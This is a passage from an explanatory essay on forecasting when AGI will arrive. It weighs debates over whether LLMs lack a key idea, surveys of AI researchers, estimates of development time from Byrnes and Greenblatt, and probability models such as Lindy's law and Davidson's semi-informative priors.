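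He also gives a more technical argument. Suppose a network like an LLM watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout through a million steps of trial and error, and developers then freeze the network's weights. The network may be able to copy how the program played at a stage it has seen. But to keep improving as the program does, the network would have to reproduce the effects of the program's later weight changes without changing its own weights.

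Some readers replied that developers could let the weights change. In February 2026 the company Sakana published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to an LLM's weights. Another reader suggested that a model could learn something from its context window, write training examples based on it, and train on them. Networks that keep retraining in this way tend to lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

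Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning. But he accepts that some system for updating an LLM's weights might work, and his argument about frozen weights wouldn't apply to it. His argument is therefore good evidence that longer contexts aren't enough, but only weak evidence against LLMs in general. If a good way to update the weights is all that AGI needs, the missing idea would be an addition to existing systems.

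In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that AI laboratories pay for practice environments where models rehearse using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. But a company with customers to serve this year might pay for these environments even if it expected not to need them in three years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

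AAAI also asked AI researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the survey's 475 participants, 67 per cent were academics and 53 per cent were from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19 per cent worked for companies.

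The question was about "scaling up" "current AI approaches", not whether LLMs can become AGI, though people often quote this result as evidence that they can't. "Current AI approaches" includes methods other than LLMs, so the doubts extend beyond LLMs. But "scaling up" suggests adding nothing new, so someone who expected AGI to be an LLM with a better memory could also have answered "unlikely".

The answers don't translate directly into a probability either. If the 76 per cent put the chance of reaching AGI by scaling at 20 per cent on average, and everyone else put it at 60 per cent, the overall average would be about 30 per cent.

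Participants also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent, about 147 people, answered the ones on robots and other embodied systems. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, sampling error alone would be about seven percentage points either way. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to choose that topic. The survey accompanied a panel that worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so it predates the best systems of 2026.

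Over 60 per cent of respondents thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. This supports Marcus, although it is unclear how to measure the symbolic share of an LLM that writes and runs its own programs.

Sarma and colleagues describe another large survey, which asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. We can't infer from a date like this which method the respondents had in mind, so we can't use it to judge whether the key idea is known.

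### A family tree of AI methods

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, draws the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks from the 1950s led to networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017, from which all of today's chatbots descend. He asks which of these ancestors AGI would share with today's chatbots.

If Amodei is right, AGI will descend from the transformer. LeCun's method would split off between deep learning and the transformer, so it would share the first three ancestors. The hybrid that Marcus expects would take some insights from deep learning and others from outside the tree. Byrnes's method is harder to place because nobody has described it, but it might share only the general idea of a neural network. Alexander expects AGI to use deep learning because it seems a reasonable way to imitate on a computer how the brain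 learns.

This is better than asking whether AGI needs a "new paradigm", because that phrase covers anything from a new type of layer to a complete replacement for neural networks. A method that splits off late can also use more of what people have already built. LeCun's networks can run on the same chips as LLMs and learn through backpropagation, but a method without backpropagation might need different software and perhaps different chips.

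Unlike species, though, AI methods often merge. ChatGPT combined the transformer with training on human preferences, and AlphaGo combined deep networks with tree search. AGI could combine an LLM with a learning method from a distant branch of AI research, and then there would be no single point at which its lineage split off.

The years on the tree are also a poor measure of how different two methods are. By Alexander's dates, 43 years separate multi-layer networks from modern deep learning, but researchers spent many of those years waiting for computers and data, so a method that branched off in 1967 wouldn't necessarily be 43 years behind.

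### Why key ideas are easier to recognise later

Nobody can be sure that an idea is key until the system that depends on it exists. In 2017 the transformer was one of several new designs for translation, and its inventors couldn't have known which design would lead to ChatGPT.

Even a good judge would have trouble picking out a key idea for AGI from among other new methods. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 new methods in a year, and one of them is a key idea. An expert recognises a key idea 90 per cent of the time, but also mistakes 5 per cent of the other methods for one. On average she would pick about 51 methods, and each would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the key idea.

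Good ideas can also look obvious once somebody has explained them. McCarthy thought alpha–beta too obvious to write down. Byrnes gives the example of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which he says confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. He adds that many elegant proofs in mathematics took a long time to find. A simple idea can therefore remain undiscovered even when many clever people are looking for it.

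Looking back also shows how hard it is to say that no more ideas are needed. Someone in 2020 might have called the transformer the last key idea for AGI, but reasoning models such as o1 also needed chain of thought, which Google's researchers described in 2022. That idea arrived within two years, so the mistake would have had little effect on a forecast. It would have mattered far more if the idea had taken decades to find, and a forecaster in 2020 couldn't have known how long it would take.

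Forecasters can limit hindsight bias by writing down today which idea, if any, they think is the last one needed for AGI, and what would count as a new one. For example, a forecaster could decide in advance that a method for updating weights after release would count as a new key idea, but a longer context window would not.

### What would change the judgment

Sarma and colleagues report that both sides expect higher benchmark scores, so higher scores won't settle the dispute. They recommend watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models can handle unfamiliar tasks, questions about cause and effect, and long multi-step problems, it becomes more likely that the key idea is already known. If the models remain unreliable despite far more compute, a key idea is probably missing.

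If progress in LLMs stalled, the missing idea might be one that has been published but neglected, or one that nobody has found yet. Alexander expects laboratories to keep scaling LLMs for as long as this works, then spend a few months trying other proposals they already have. If one of these succeeded, the idea had been neglected, but if several years of well-funded attempts failed, it would be more likely that nobody had found it.

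LeCun's claims are fairly easy to test. A household robot that could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen would support them if it ran on a world model learned from video, and count against them if it ran on an LLM. Byrnes's claims are harder to test. The lack of impressive brain-like programs is only weak evidence against them, because he expects the new method to seem irrelevant until shortly before AGI. An LLM that built a large company by itself would be strong evidence against them.

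Suppose a forecaster watches for an LLM that can spend six months in an unfamiliar job and improve as much as a new employee would. The table gives invented probabilities for each state of the key idea, and for such a model appearing by the end of 2028 if that state holds. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed outcome in that state, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

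| Key idea | Probability now | Chance of such a model by 2028 | Probability if it appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and being scaled | 50% | 60% | 81% | 32% |
| Published but neglected | 20% | 20% | 11% | 25% |
| Not yet found | 30% | 10% | 8% | 43% |

For the first row, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the same calculation gives 0.04 and 0.03 for the others, for a total of 0.37. If such a model appears, the first row's probability therefore rises from 50 per cent to 0.30 / 0.37, or 81 per cent. If no such model appears, it falls only to 32 per cent, because the forecaster had given a 20 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.4) that LLMs were the right method but would need longer than 2028.

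## How long development would take once the idea is known

After someone publishes the last key idea, people still have to write a working program, debug it, make it fast and train it at full size. Byrnes expects this to add only a couple of years for the brain-like method he thinks will replace LLMs, though he says nobody can be sure. If someone publishes that method in 2035, AGI would arrive in about 2037 by his estimate, compared with 2061 based on the 26-year backpropagation interval.

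His estimate used to be longer. In 2021 he thought it plausible, meaning more than 25 per cent likely, that development would take less than ten years. Nobody has had such a method to develop since then, so his shorter estimate is not based on a direct test.

### What Byrnes and George disagree about

Byrnes gives his reasons in a 2024 reply to Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher who co-founded Numenta and Vicarious and moved to DeepMind when it bought Vicarious in 2022. Both men doubt that LLMs will become AGI, and both think the missing piece may be the cortex's learning algorithm. George compares LLMs to airships, which large, successful companies were building while the Wright brothers worked on an airplane that still performed much worse.

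George and Byrnes disagree about how much time people will have to react. In a podcast interview, George said that AI would develop gradually, so people could notice problems and adapt. He also pointed out that progress won't be infinitely fast. Byrnes answers that progress could be far slower than infinitely fast and still be too fast for anyone to adapt. Byrnes doesn't attribute a number of years to George, so the exchange doesn't offer a competing estimate of development time.

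The part of the reply that Byrnes cites also doesn't mention any of the three standard intervals. The closest it comes is mentioning the decade after AlexNet, when the industry built up its chips, software, training data and workforce. Byrnes argues against using that decade as a guide, because a new method could have all of these immediately.

In one online exchange, a sceptic thought it extremely unlikely that a new method could go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Another participant imagined telling someone in 2018 that a method known from a paper or two would have 40,000 papers and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it seven years later, as LLMs did. The sceptical answer was that backpropagation took 41 years to reach AlexNet, based on a date of 2011 for AlexNet. These examples show how much the growth of a method can vary, but neither ended in AGI. The seven years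 from 2018 don't include the step from a popular method to a system that can do nearly all intellectual work.

### The case for a short wait

Byrnes's 2021 estimate started from the seven years between AlexNet in 2012 and OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. During those years Google and Facebook released the main software tools for deep learning, and Google built its first chip designed for neural networks. Byrnes shortened this to between three and six years. A very different learning method might need new tools and perhaps new chips, but the data centres would already exist, and many people would already know how to divide a calculation among thousands of processors.

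Training could also take a long time, since people need decades to grow up. Byrnes thinks an AI could read and watch videos 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which would reduce 30 years of experience to between four months and three years. For practice that can't be sped up, he suggests running copies in parallel. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned.

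One reader thought parallel training could save even more time. In one experiment, an image-recognition network needed only 3,000 large training steps instead of 117,000 small ones, so with unlimited hardware it could have finished in a thirty-ninth of the time. But Byrnes accepts that some learning, though he doesn't know how much, has to happen in order, just as a student has to learn multiplication before advanced algebra. If ten of the 30 years had to happen in order and the AI learned ten times as fast as a person, each training run would last at least a year. Two years of development would then allow at most two full-sized runs. Byrnes thinks one or two could be enough after many smaller experiments, and believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once.

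Whether the wait for hardware is over depends on how much compute the method needs. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over the first 30 years of life. She multiplied this by around 1,000, giving 10²⁷, because current models need far more data than people do and machines are often less efficient than their living counterparts. She gave this approach to estimating compute a weight of only 5 per cent.

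A cluster of 10,000 modern chips could repeat GPT-3's training in under a day and do 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. The same cluster would need eight years to do 10²⁷ FLOP, and 100,000 such chips would need between nine and ten months. If training took 10²⁴ FLOP, a company could start at once, but if it took 10²⁷, only the richest companies could afford repeated attempts.

Byrnes thinks Cotra's extra factor should be less than one. The 10¹⁵ figure is already in computer operations, so in his view a penalty for the inefficiency of machines counts that inefficiency twice. A programmer may also find shortcuts, such as replacing a loop of 30 nerve cells that produces a steady rhythm with one sine function. He has since guessed that a brain-like AI would need 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 50,000 times less than Cotra's 10²⁷. No test can settle the disagreement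 until someone has the algorithm.

### Why a first version might be slow to improve

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out the main objections in comments on a 2025 essay by Byrnes. He expects weaker, very inefficient versions of a new method to come first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while.

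The ImageNet record gives some idea of how long "a while" could be. A thousandfold saving takes ten halvings of compute. At Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate of nine months per halving, that would take seven and a half years. Their full range gives about three to 21 years. Image recognition may be a poor guide to a brain-like method, but its rate of progress has at least been measured.

Whether to add those years depends on whether the definition of AGI limits its cost. If it doesn't, a laboratory that can afford the wasteful version has AGI as soon as that version works. Open Philanthropy requires AGI to cost no more than the people it replaces, so under its definition those years count until the method is cheap enough.

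Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet getting this far took many years of research. He thinks the brain is far more complex than an LLM. Byrnes asked him what people had changed since 2019 to get the same results from less compute. Greenblatt suggested a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but said that much of the work was secret and that nobody understood the gains since GPT-3 very well. Even the best-documented recent case of a simple idea taking years therefore lacks a clear account of which changes produced the gains.

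Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations. Suppose ten of them are still missing when a brain-like program first works, and each takes six months to find. That adds five years if researchers have to find them in order, but only six months if ten teams can search at the same time.

Byrnes replies that a program with ten pieces missing wouldn't impress anybody, because LLMs would still be better. He expects the new method to look useful only when it is nearly complete. He thinks the remaining 0 to 30 person-years of research would then take at most about two calendar years.

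Byrnes's two years start when the method becomes impressive, which could be long after its publication. He notes that few researchers follow George's work, though George's algorithms may already hold the record on a benchmark or two. If one of George's papers turned out to contain the last key idea for AGI, development would already have begun, and a forecaster counting from publication would have to add the years of obscurity to Byrnes's two.

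Greenblatt thinks developers would get useful results sooner by training an early version to imitate human writing. Byrnes doubts this would help. He says that a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and that a habit of repeating it instead would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt answers that people do learn a lot by copying others. They disagree mostly about how the cortex learns, so the disagreement will be hard to resolve until someone works that out.

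The two are closer on dates than the argument suggests. Greenblatt estimates that the transition would take about six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of it taking about a decade.

### How long Go programs spent in the human range

Greenblatt says that Go programs took many years to improve from the level of weak players to that of the best. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. He says that it took a lot of work to get a program like this to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to get it well past the best players.

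| What is timed | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field | A program beats a beginner, 1968 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 years |
| Deep networks for Go | Amateur strength, December 2014 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 15 months |
| One training run of AlphaGo Zero | Around the thousandth-best human | Better than the best human | 25 hours |

The 48 years include long waits for ideas. Go programs got much stronger after the invention of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, but one still needed a nine-stone head start to beat a professional in 2008, and another needed four stones in 2013. The 25 hours come from a run in 2017, after DeepMind had worked out what to build. The 15 months are the closest match to the development time that matters for AGI, because a capable, well-funded team spent them improving a method that had just begun to work. This favours Byrnes,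 although a Go program could practise millions of times without leaving the computer.

Greenblatt used the AlphaGo Zero run to estimate how much extra compute it takes to cross the range of human skill. Between hours 15 and 40, compute grew a little less than threefold and the program improved by about 1.9 standard deviations of human playing strength. Allowing for other evidence, he thinks ten times the compute improved play by two to four standard deviations. Going from the level of a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a level far beyond the best player, 7.5 above the median, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute.

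For AI in general, he expects tenfold more compute to produce a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations once systems match top humans. If that rate held throughout, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much compute. A laboratory that increased its compute tenfold every year, which few could do for long, would need about one and a half to two and a half years at the Go rates and more than four and a half at the slower rate.

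The evidence on Go, existing chips and software tools is fairly good, and Byrnes and Greenblatt mostly agree about it. Judgement is needed to estimate how complex the brain's method is, how inefficient a first version would be and when people would notice it. A couple of years seems reasonable as a low estimate but too short as a central one, because it leaves little time for failed training runs or missing components. Even with good funding, it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT.

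### Removing old waits from the 42 years

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose between Byrnes and Greenblatt can start from a past interval and subtract the waits that no longer apply. The table below divides the 42 years from 1970 to AlexNet into waits for compute, data and technique in different ways, to show how much the estimate depends on the division. The figures are illustrative, but someone could defend the view in each row.

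| View of the 42 years | Compute | Data | Technique | Left without the compute wait | Left without the compute and data waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a wait for compute | 32 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Mixed | 20 | 7 | 15 | 22 | 15 |
| Mostly a wait for technique | 10 | 4 | 28 | 32 | 28 |

Gwern's argument that the main obstacle was a lack of cheap computers supports the first row. Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader gives some support to the last row, because it improved more from later methods than from extra images. The last row's 28 years include the 16 that backpropagation took to become well known in neural-network research. If a useful method could no longer remain little known for so long, those 16 years should also be subtracted, leaving 12.

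For a method that can learn from existing text, the last column applies, which gives 7 to 28 years. A method that has to gather its own experience, as a robot might, may have to wait for new data, so the second-to-last column is safer. If the last key idea appears in 2030, a text-based method would produce AGI between 2037 and 2058, before any correction for the harder end point or the larger workforce.

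The three waits overlapped, but this subtraction treats them as if they came one after another. Suppose sufficiently cheap computing arrived in 2007, enough labelled pictures in 2009 and the last training technique in 2010, and that putting them together took two years. If cheap computing, or even both computing and pictures, had been available in 1970, the system would still have arrived in 2012, because researchers would still have had to wait until 2010 for the technique.

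That would be true only if people found techniques at the same speed without computers to test them on, which is unlikely. If easier experiments had brought the last technique forward to 1985, the system could have arrived in 1987, after 17 years instead of 42. For each wait, the forecaster should therefore estimate how much earlier the whole system would have worked without it. Historical records don't show this directly, so the forecaster should try several ways of dividing the interval between the waits and keep the resulting range.

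### More researchers and harder ideas

Extra researchers can shorten only the time spent on technique. If speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many would cut the 15 years in the mixed row to one and a half.

But ideas may also have become harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because the number of researchers grew so much.

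The same square-root rule has to apply to both workforce figures. If 18 times as many chip researchers produced no increase in speed, each step had become √18, or about 4.2, times as hard. If AI research has become harder to the same degree, a workforce 100 times as large makes it √100 / 4.2, or about 2.4, times as fast. Development would then take about six years instead of 15.

A new method might avoid some of the diminishing returns that Bloom and his colleagues found in chip research, because a method's first improvements are usually the easiest. Chips had been improving along one path for decades by the time of their study, and current LLM research resembles that situation more closely than research on a method with few followers does.

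A larger workforce shortens development only if people work on the right method. The sceptic in the exchange about seven years argued that money for unusual ideas is scarce, and said that even Sutton had described fundamental AI research as hard to fund. If the method stays obscure for ten of the 15 years and the larger workforce speeds up only the last five, those five shrink to about two, and the total is about 12 years instead of six.

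### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems can add to the development effort without more hiring. In METR's study of Anthropic, staff felt about 12 times as productive with AI, but benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier. The two figures have different baselines, but both could be roughly right if AI speeds up only some of the work.

If 52 per cent of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole goes

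1 / (0.48 + 0.52 / 12) = 1.9

times as fast. Even if AI did its 52 per cent instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 1 / 0.48, or 2.1. Further gains would have to come from the other 48 per cent, which might include waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

Outsiders can't fully check the 1.9x speedup, and some of it may come from higher spending. A forecaster who has already adjusted for more money and staff would count that part twice. Dividing six years of development by 1.9 gives a little over three years, which is better treated as the low end of a range than as the new estimate.

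The measurement also comes from a company improving LLMs with tools and tests developed over years. Developers of an unfamiliar method would need more help with work such as designing new tests, which AI is still weak at.

Byrnes expects LLMs to remain useful tools for researchers, like a search engine or a programming library, rather than to find the new method by themselves. He agrees that a brain-like AI could eventually improve its own design, but he thinks most of the development would be over by then.

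One reader of his reply to George took the possibility more seriously and suggested that an LLM trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as GPT-4, might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes, yet just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within one or two years. The reader claimed only that nobody could confidently rule this out before somebody had trained such a model.

Development time also depends on how much compute training needs, which is disputed. If training takes two weeks on a few dozen chips, as Byrnes's figures roughly imply, AI researchers could test one design after another with little waiting. But if each serious test needs a large data centre for most of a year, even very fast AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

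## Turning intervals into probabilities

The simplest way to turn the three standard intervals into a forecast is to weight each one by how well it fits AGI, with the weights adding up to 100 per cent. If a forecaster gives 60 per cent to the transformer's 5 years, 25 per cent to backpropagation's 42 and 15 per cent to AlphaGo's 73, the median is 5 years, because the 5-year case has more than half of the weight. A second forecaster who gives them 20, 40 and 40 per cent gets a median of 42 years. Their medians differ only because they disagree about which cases resemble AGI.

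In this version, the median jumps from 5 years to 42 if the weight on the 5-year case falls from 51 per cent to 49, because the mixture allows only three exact waits. Nobody thinks AGI will take exactly 5, 42 or 73 years, so it is better to treat each interval as a median and spread the probability around it. A simple way to do this is to assume a constant chance of success each year, which is about 13 per cent for a median of 5 years, 1.6 per cent for 42 and 0.9 per cent for 73.

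| Weights on 5, 42 and 73 years | Median, exact waits | Median, spread waits | AGI within 10 years, exact waits | AGI within 10 years, spread waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 25, 15 | 5 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20, 40, 40 | 42 | 37 | 20% | 25% |

Spreading the waits brings the two forecasters closer together, but the weights still matter more than anything else.

A forecaster who counts from the transformer also has to allow for the nine years that have passed without AGI. With spread waits, the chance of nine years without AGI was 29 per cent in the 5-year case, 86 per cent in the 42-year case and 92 per cent in the 73-year case. Multiplying these by the original weights of 60, 25 and 15 and scaling the results to add to 100 gives new weights of 33, 41 and 26. The median wait from 2026 is then about 24 years. A forecaster who thinks the last key idea is still missing should keep the original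 weights and start counting when that idea appears.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule that the expected remaining life of something is about equal to the time it has already lasted. Applying it requires only that elapsed time, with no weights.

Let *a* be the years waited so far and *T* the full length of the wait. If we have no idea whether we are near the beginning or the end, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait will last more than *t* further years if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, or in other words if *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). So

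P(more than *t* further years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*).

This equals one half when *t* = *a*, so the median further wait is *a* years. It equals three quarters when *t* = *a*/3, so the wait has a 25 per cent chance of ending within *a*/3 years.

In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate a median wait of nine years for a new paradigm, with a 25 per cent chance that something as revolutionary as the transformer appears within three. Counting from modern deep learning instead gives a median of 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs another advance of this size should see a 25 per cent chance of that advance within three to five years, which is about when people who trust LLMs expect AGI.

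The distribution also has a very long tail. The same formula gives a 10 per cent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 81 years.

Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that extra researchers usually make up for this, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He therefore treats the rule as an upper bound. However, it can only bound his central estimate, since the rule gives an even chance of a longer wait.

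A bigger problem is that the answer depends on which landmark the forecaster counts from. The table applies the rule to other dates on Alexander's list.

| Last advance of the same size | Years since, in 2026 | Median further wait | 25 per cent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 2 years | 0.7 years |
| Training on human preferences, 2022 | 4 | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
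| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16 years | 5.3 years |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 59 years | 19.7 years |

The median date is 2028 if AGI needs one more idea like chain of thought and 2085 if it needs something as basic as the multi-layer network. To choose a row, the forecaster has to know how big the missing idea is. The list may also be skewed toward recent advances, since four of its six entries date from 2010 or later. Progress may have sped up, or recent advances may look more important now than they will in fifty years.

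Past gaps can't settle whether the rule works. Take the 43-year gap on Alexander's list, from 1967 to 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1977 would have expected ten more years, which was 23 too few, and someone who applied it in 2000 would have expected 33 more, which was 23 too many. The median is too short in the first half of any gap and too long in the second. Similarly, the wait ends within *a*/3 years only for people who ask during the last quarter of the gap. So if we score the rule at every moment of a completed gap, its predictions will come true exactly as often as they should, for a gap of any length, even an invented one. A real test would fix the dates in advance, say 1 January 1990 in a hundred different fields, and include the gaps that are still open.

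The assumption that we are at a random point in the wait is also questionable. A comment under the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that probably many more people are interested in AGI timing near the end of the wait than at the beginning. If their number doubles every five years until AGI arrives, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the last five years. This would make AGI look close, but it assumes that we are random members of that group instead of at a random point in the wait. If interest in AI keeps growing for another century without AGI, people asking today will have been a small early minority.

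Lindy's law here estimates when the new idea will appear, so a forecaster who wants a date for AGI has to add development time. Byrnes expects development to take two years, while getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five. For AGI to arrive within ten years, the idea would have to appear within eight years if development takes two, or within five if it takes five. If the wait is counted from the transformer, the probabilities are 8/17 and 5/14, respectively.

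| AGI within | No development time | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| 10 years | 53% | 47% | 36% |
| 20 years | 69% | 67% | 63% |

Alexander's 25 per cent chance within three years therefore becomes a 25 per cent chance within five or eight years. Development time matters most for early dates, which his argument is about.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

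The Open Philanthropy report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from a close relative of Lindy's law and tries to correct its main fault. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year since has heard only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by a certain date. The answer is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more detailed evidence.

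The starting point is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. For someone who knows only that it has risen on all *N* days observed, the rule gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

If each year of AGI research since 1956 counts as a failed trial, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 per cent chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth participants a 50 per cent chance of AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99 per cent.

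Laplace's rule becomes Lindy's law when the trials are very short, so Lindy's law has the same fault. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Lindy's law implies we should expect it to stand for about another month, although we know that buildings last longer.

His remedy is to choose a lower chance of success for the first trial. Call it *p*. Starting with this chance is like having seen one success in 1/*p* imaginary trials. After *n* real failures, there has been one success in *n* + 1/*p* trials, so

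P(next trial succeeds) = 1 / (*n* + 1/*p*).

With *p* = 1/300 and the 70 years since 1956, the chance for the next year is 1/370. For the next ten years, we multiply the chances of failure:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379.

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent. With *p* = 1/100 it is about 5.6 per cent, and with Laplace's *p* = 1/2 it is 12.3 per cent.

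Seventy years of failure barely lower an estimate of AGI's annual chance that was already low. A chance of 1/300 falls to 1/370, and 1/1,000 falls to 1/1,070, whereas Laplace's 1/2 falls to 1/72. So people who say AGI is very unlikely soon because the field has failed for so long are mostly relying on something other than those failures. In this model, only someone who in 1956 already expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years can reach a very low estimate now.

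### The three intervals in Davidson's formula

A first-trial chance of *p* is equivalent to an initial median wait of 1/*p* − 1 trials, which is 299 years for *p* = 1/300. We can therefore put a past interval straight into the formula. If *m* is the median wait that seemed reasonable at the start, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years after *n* failures is

(*m* + *n*) / (*m* + *n* + *t*).

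Lindy's law is the case where *m* is zero, which means having no expectation beforehand that the task would take any time. The table gives the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 for several values of *m* and two starting years.

| Median wait expected at the start | Counting from 2017 | Counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years (Lindy's law) | 52.6% | 12.5% |
| 5 years | 41.7% | 11.8% |
| 42 years | 16.4% | 8.2% |
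| 73 years | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| 299 years (*p* = 1/300) | 3.1% | 2.6% |

If the count starts in 1956, choosing 5 years rather than 73 changes the result by less than a factor of two, because 70 years of failure largely outweigh the optimism of assuming a short interval. The same choice changes the result almost fourfold if the count starts in 2017. Starting in 2017 makes sense only if the failures before the transformer are weak evidence about the chances since then, for example because nobody had the necessary idea.

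Davidson mostly counts from 1956 but also tries other years. One is 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain first became affordable. Another is 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Ancient technology changed so slowly that he counts the years from 5000 BC to 1956 as a few hundred trials at most. Counting every year equally would make the chance of AGI by 2036 tiny.

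### Choosing the chance for the first trial

To choose *p*, Davidson uses four reference classes and asks what first-trial chance would suit each.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | Ten such attempts, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 |
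| Technology that transforms work and society | Two such changes in history | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Rate at which mathematicians settle them | About 1/170 |

The top row comes closest to comparing past intervals, and Davidson thinks it is the most informative. A median of 75 years would directly give *p* = 1/76. His cautious figure is much lower, partly because the list contains only successes. It amounts to a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years of trying. The row on high-impact technologies guards against optimism, since a method that gave every ambitious project a good chance would predict far too many technological revolutions.

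Of the four arguments, the one from mathematics has the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson calls all four fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He thinks someone else could reasonably disagree with his figures by a factor of three or more.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of Tom Davidson's model, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability, *p*, as 4 per cent. His best guess is 1/300, and 4 per cent is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. Setting *p* to 4 per cent would raise the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 2.6 to 9.6 per cent.

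### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2025 than in 1965. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years that have gone into AI. He uses a percentage because extra research tends to bring diminishing returns. Adding 100 researcher-years to a total of 1,000 probably advances a field more than adding 100 to a total of a million.

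His figures for growth are 11 per cent a year for AI, judging by the number of published papers, and 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole. At 11 per cent, total researcher-years pass through about two and a half times as many 1 per cent steps each year as at 4.3 per cent. If a calendar year suits an ordinary field, a year of AI research counts as about two and a half. Using his growth rates up to 2036 and *p* = 1/300 for a calendar year, the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 is

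2.5 × 10 / (299 + 2.5 × 70 + 2.5 × 10) = 5 per cent,

about twice the figure for calendar years.

A third definition counts each 1 per cent increase in the compute used for the largest training run. It suits people who think compute drives progress, and it gives AGI a higher probability because compute has grown fast. It also requires converting between compute and research. Davidson assumes that one doubling of total research is as likely to produce AGI as about five doublings of compute, based partly on how far improved methods had reduced the compute needed for ImageNet.

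The table shows his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by 2020.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 per cent more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 per cent more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's overall estimate | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central overall estimate starts with weights of 30 per cent on each definition and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. It then shifts weight away from the versions that gave the highest probability of success before 2020. The low, central and high estimates of the probability of AGI by 2100 are 5, 20 and 35 per cent.

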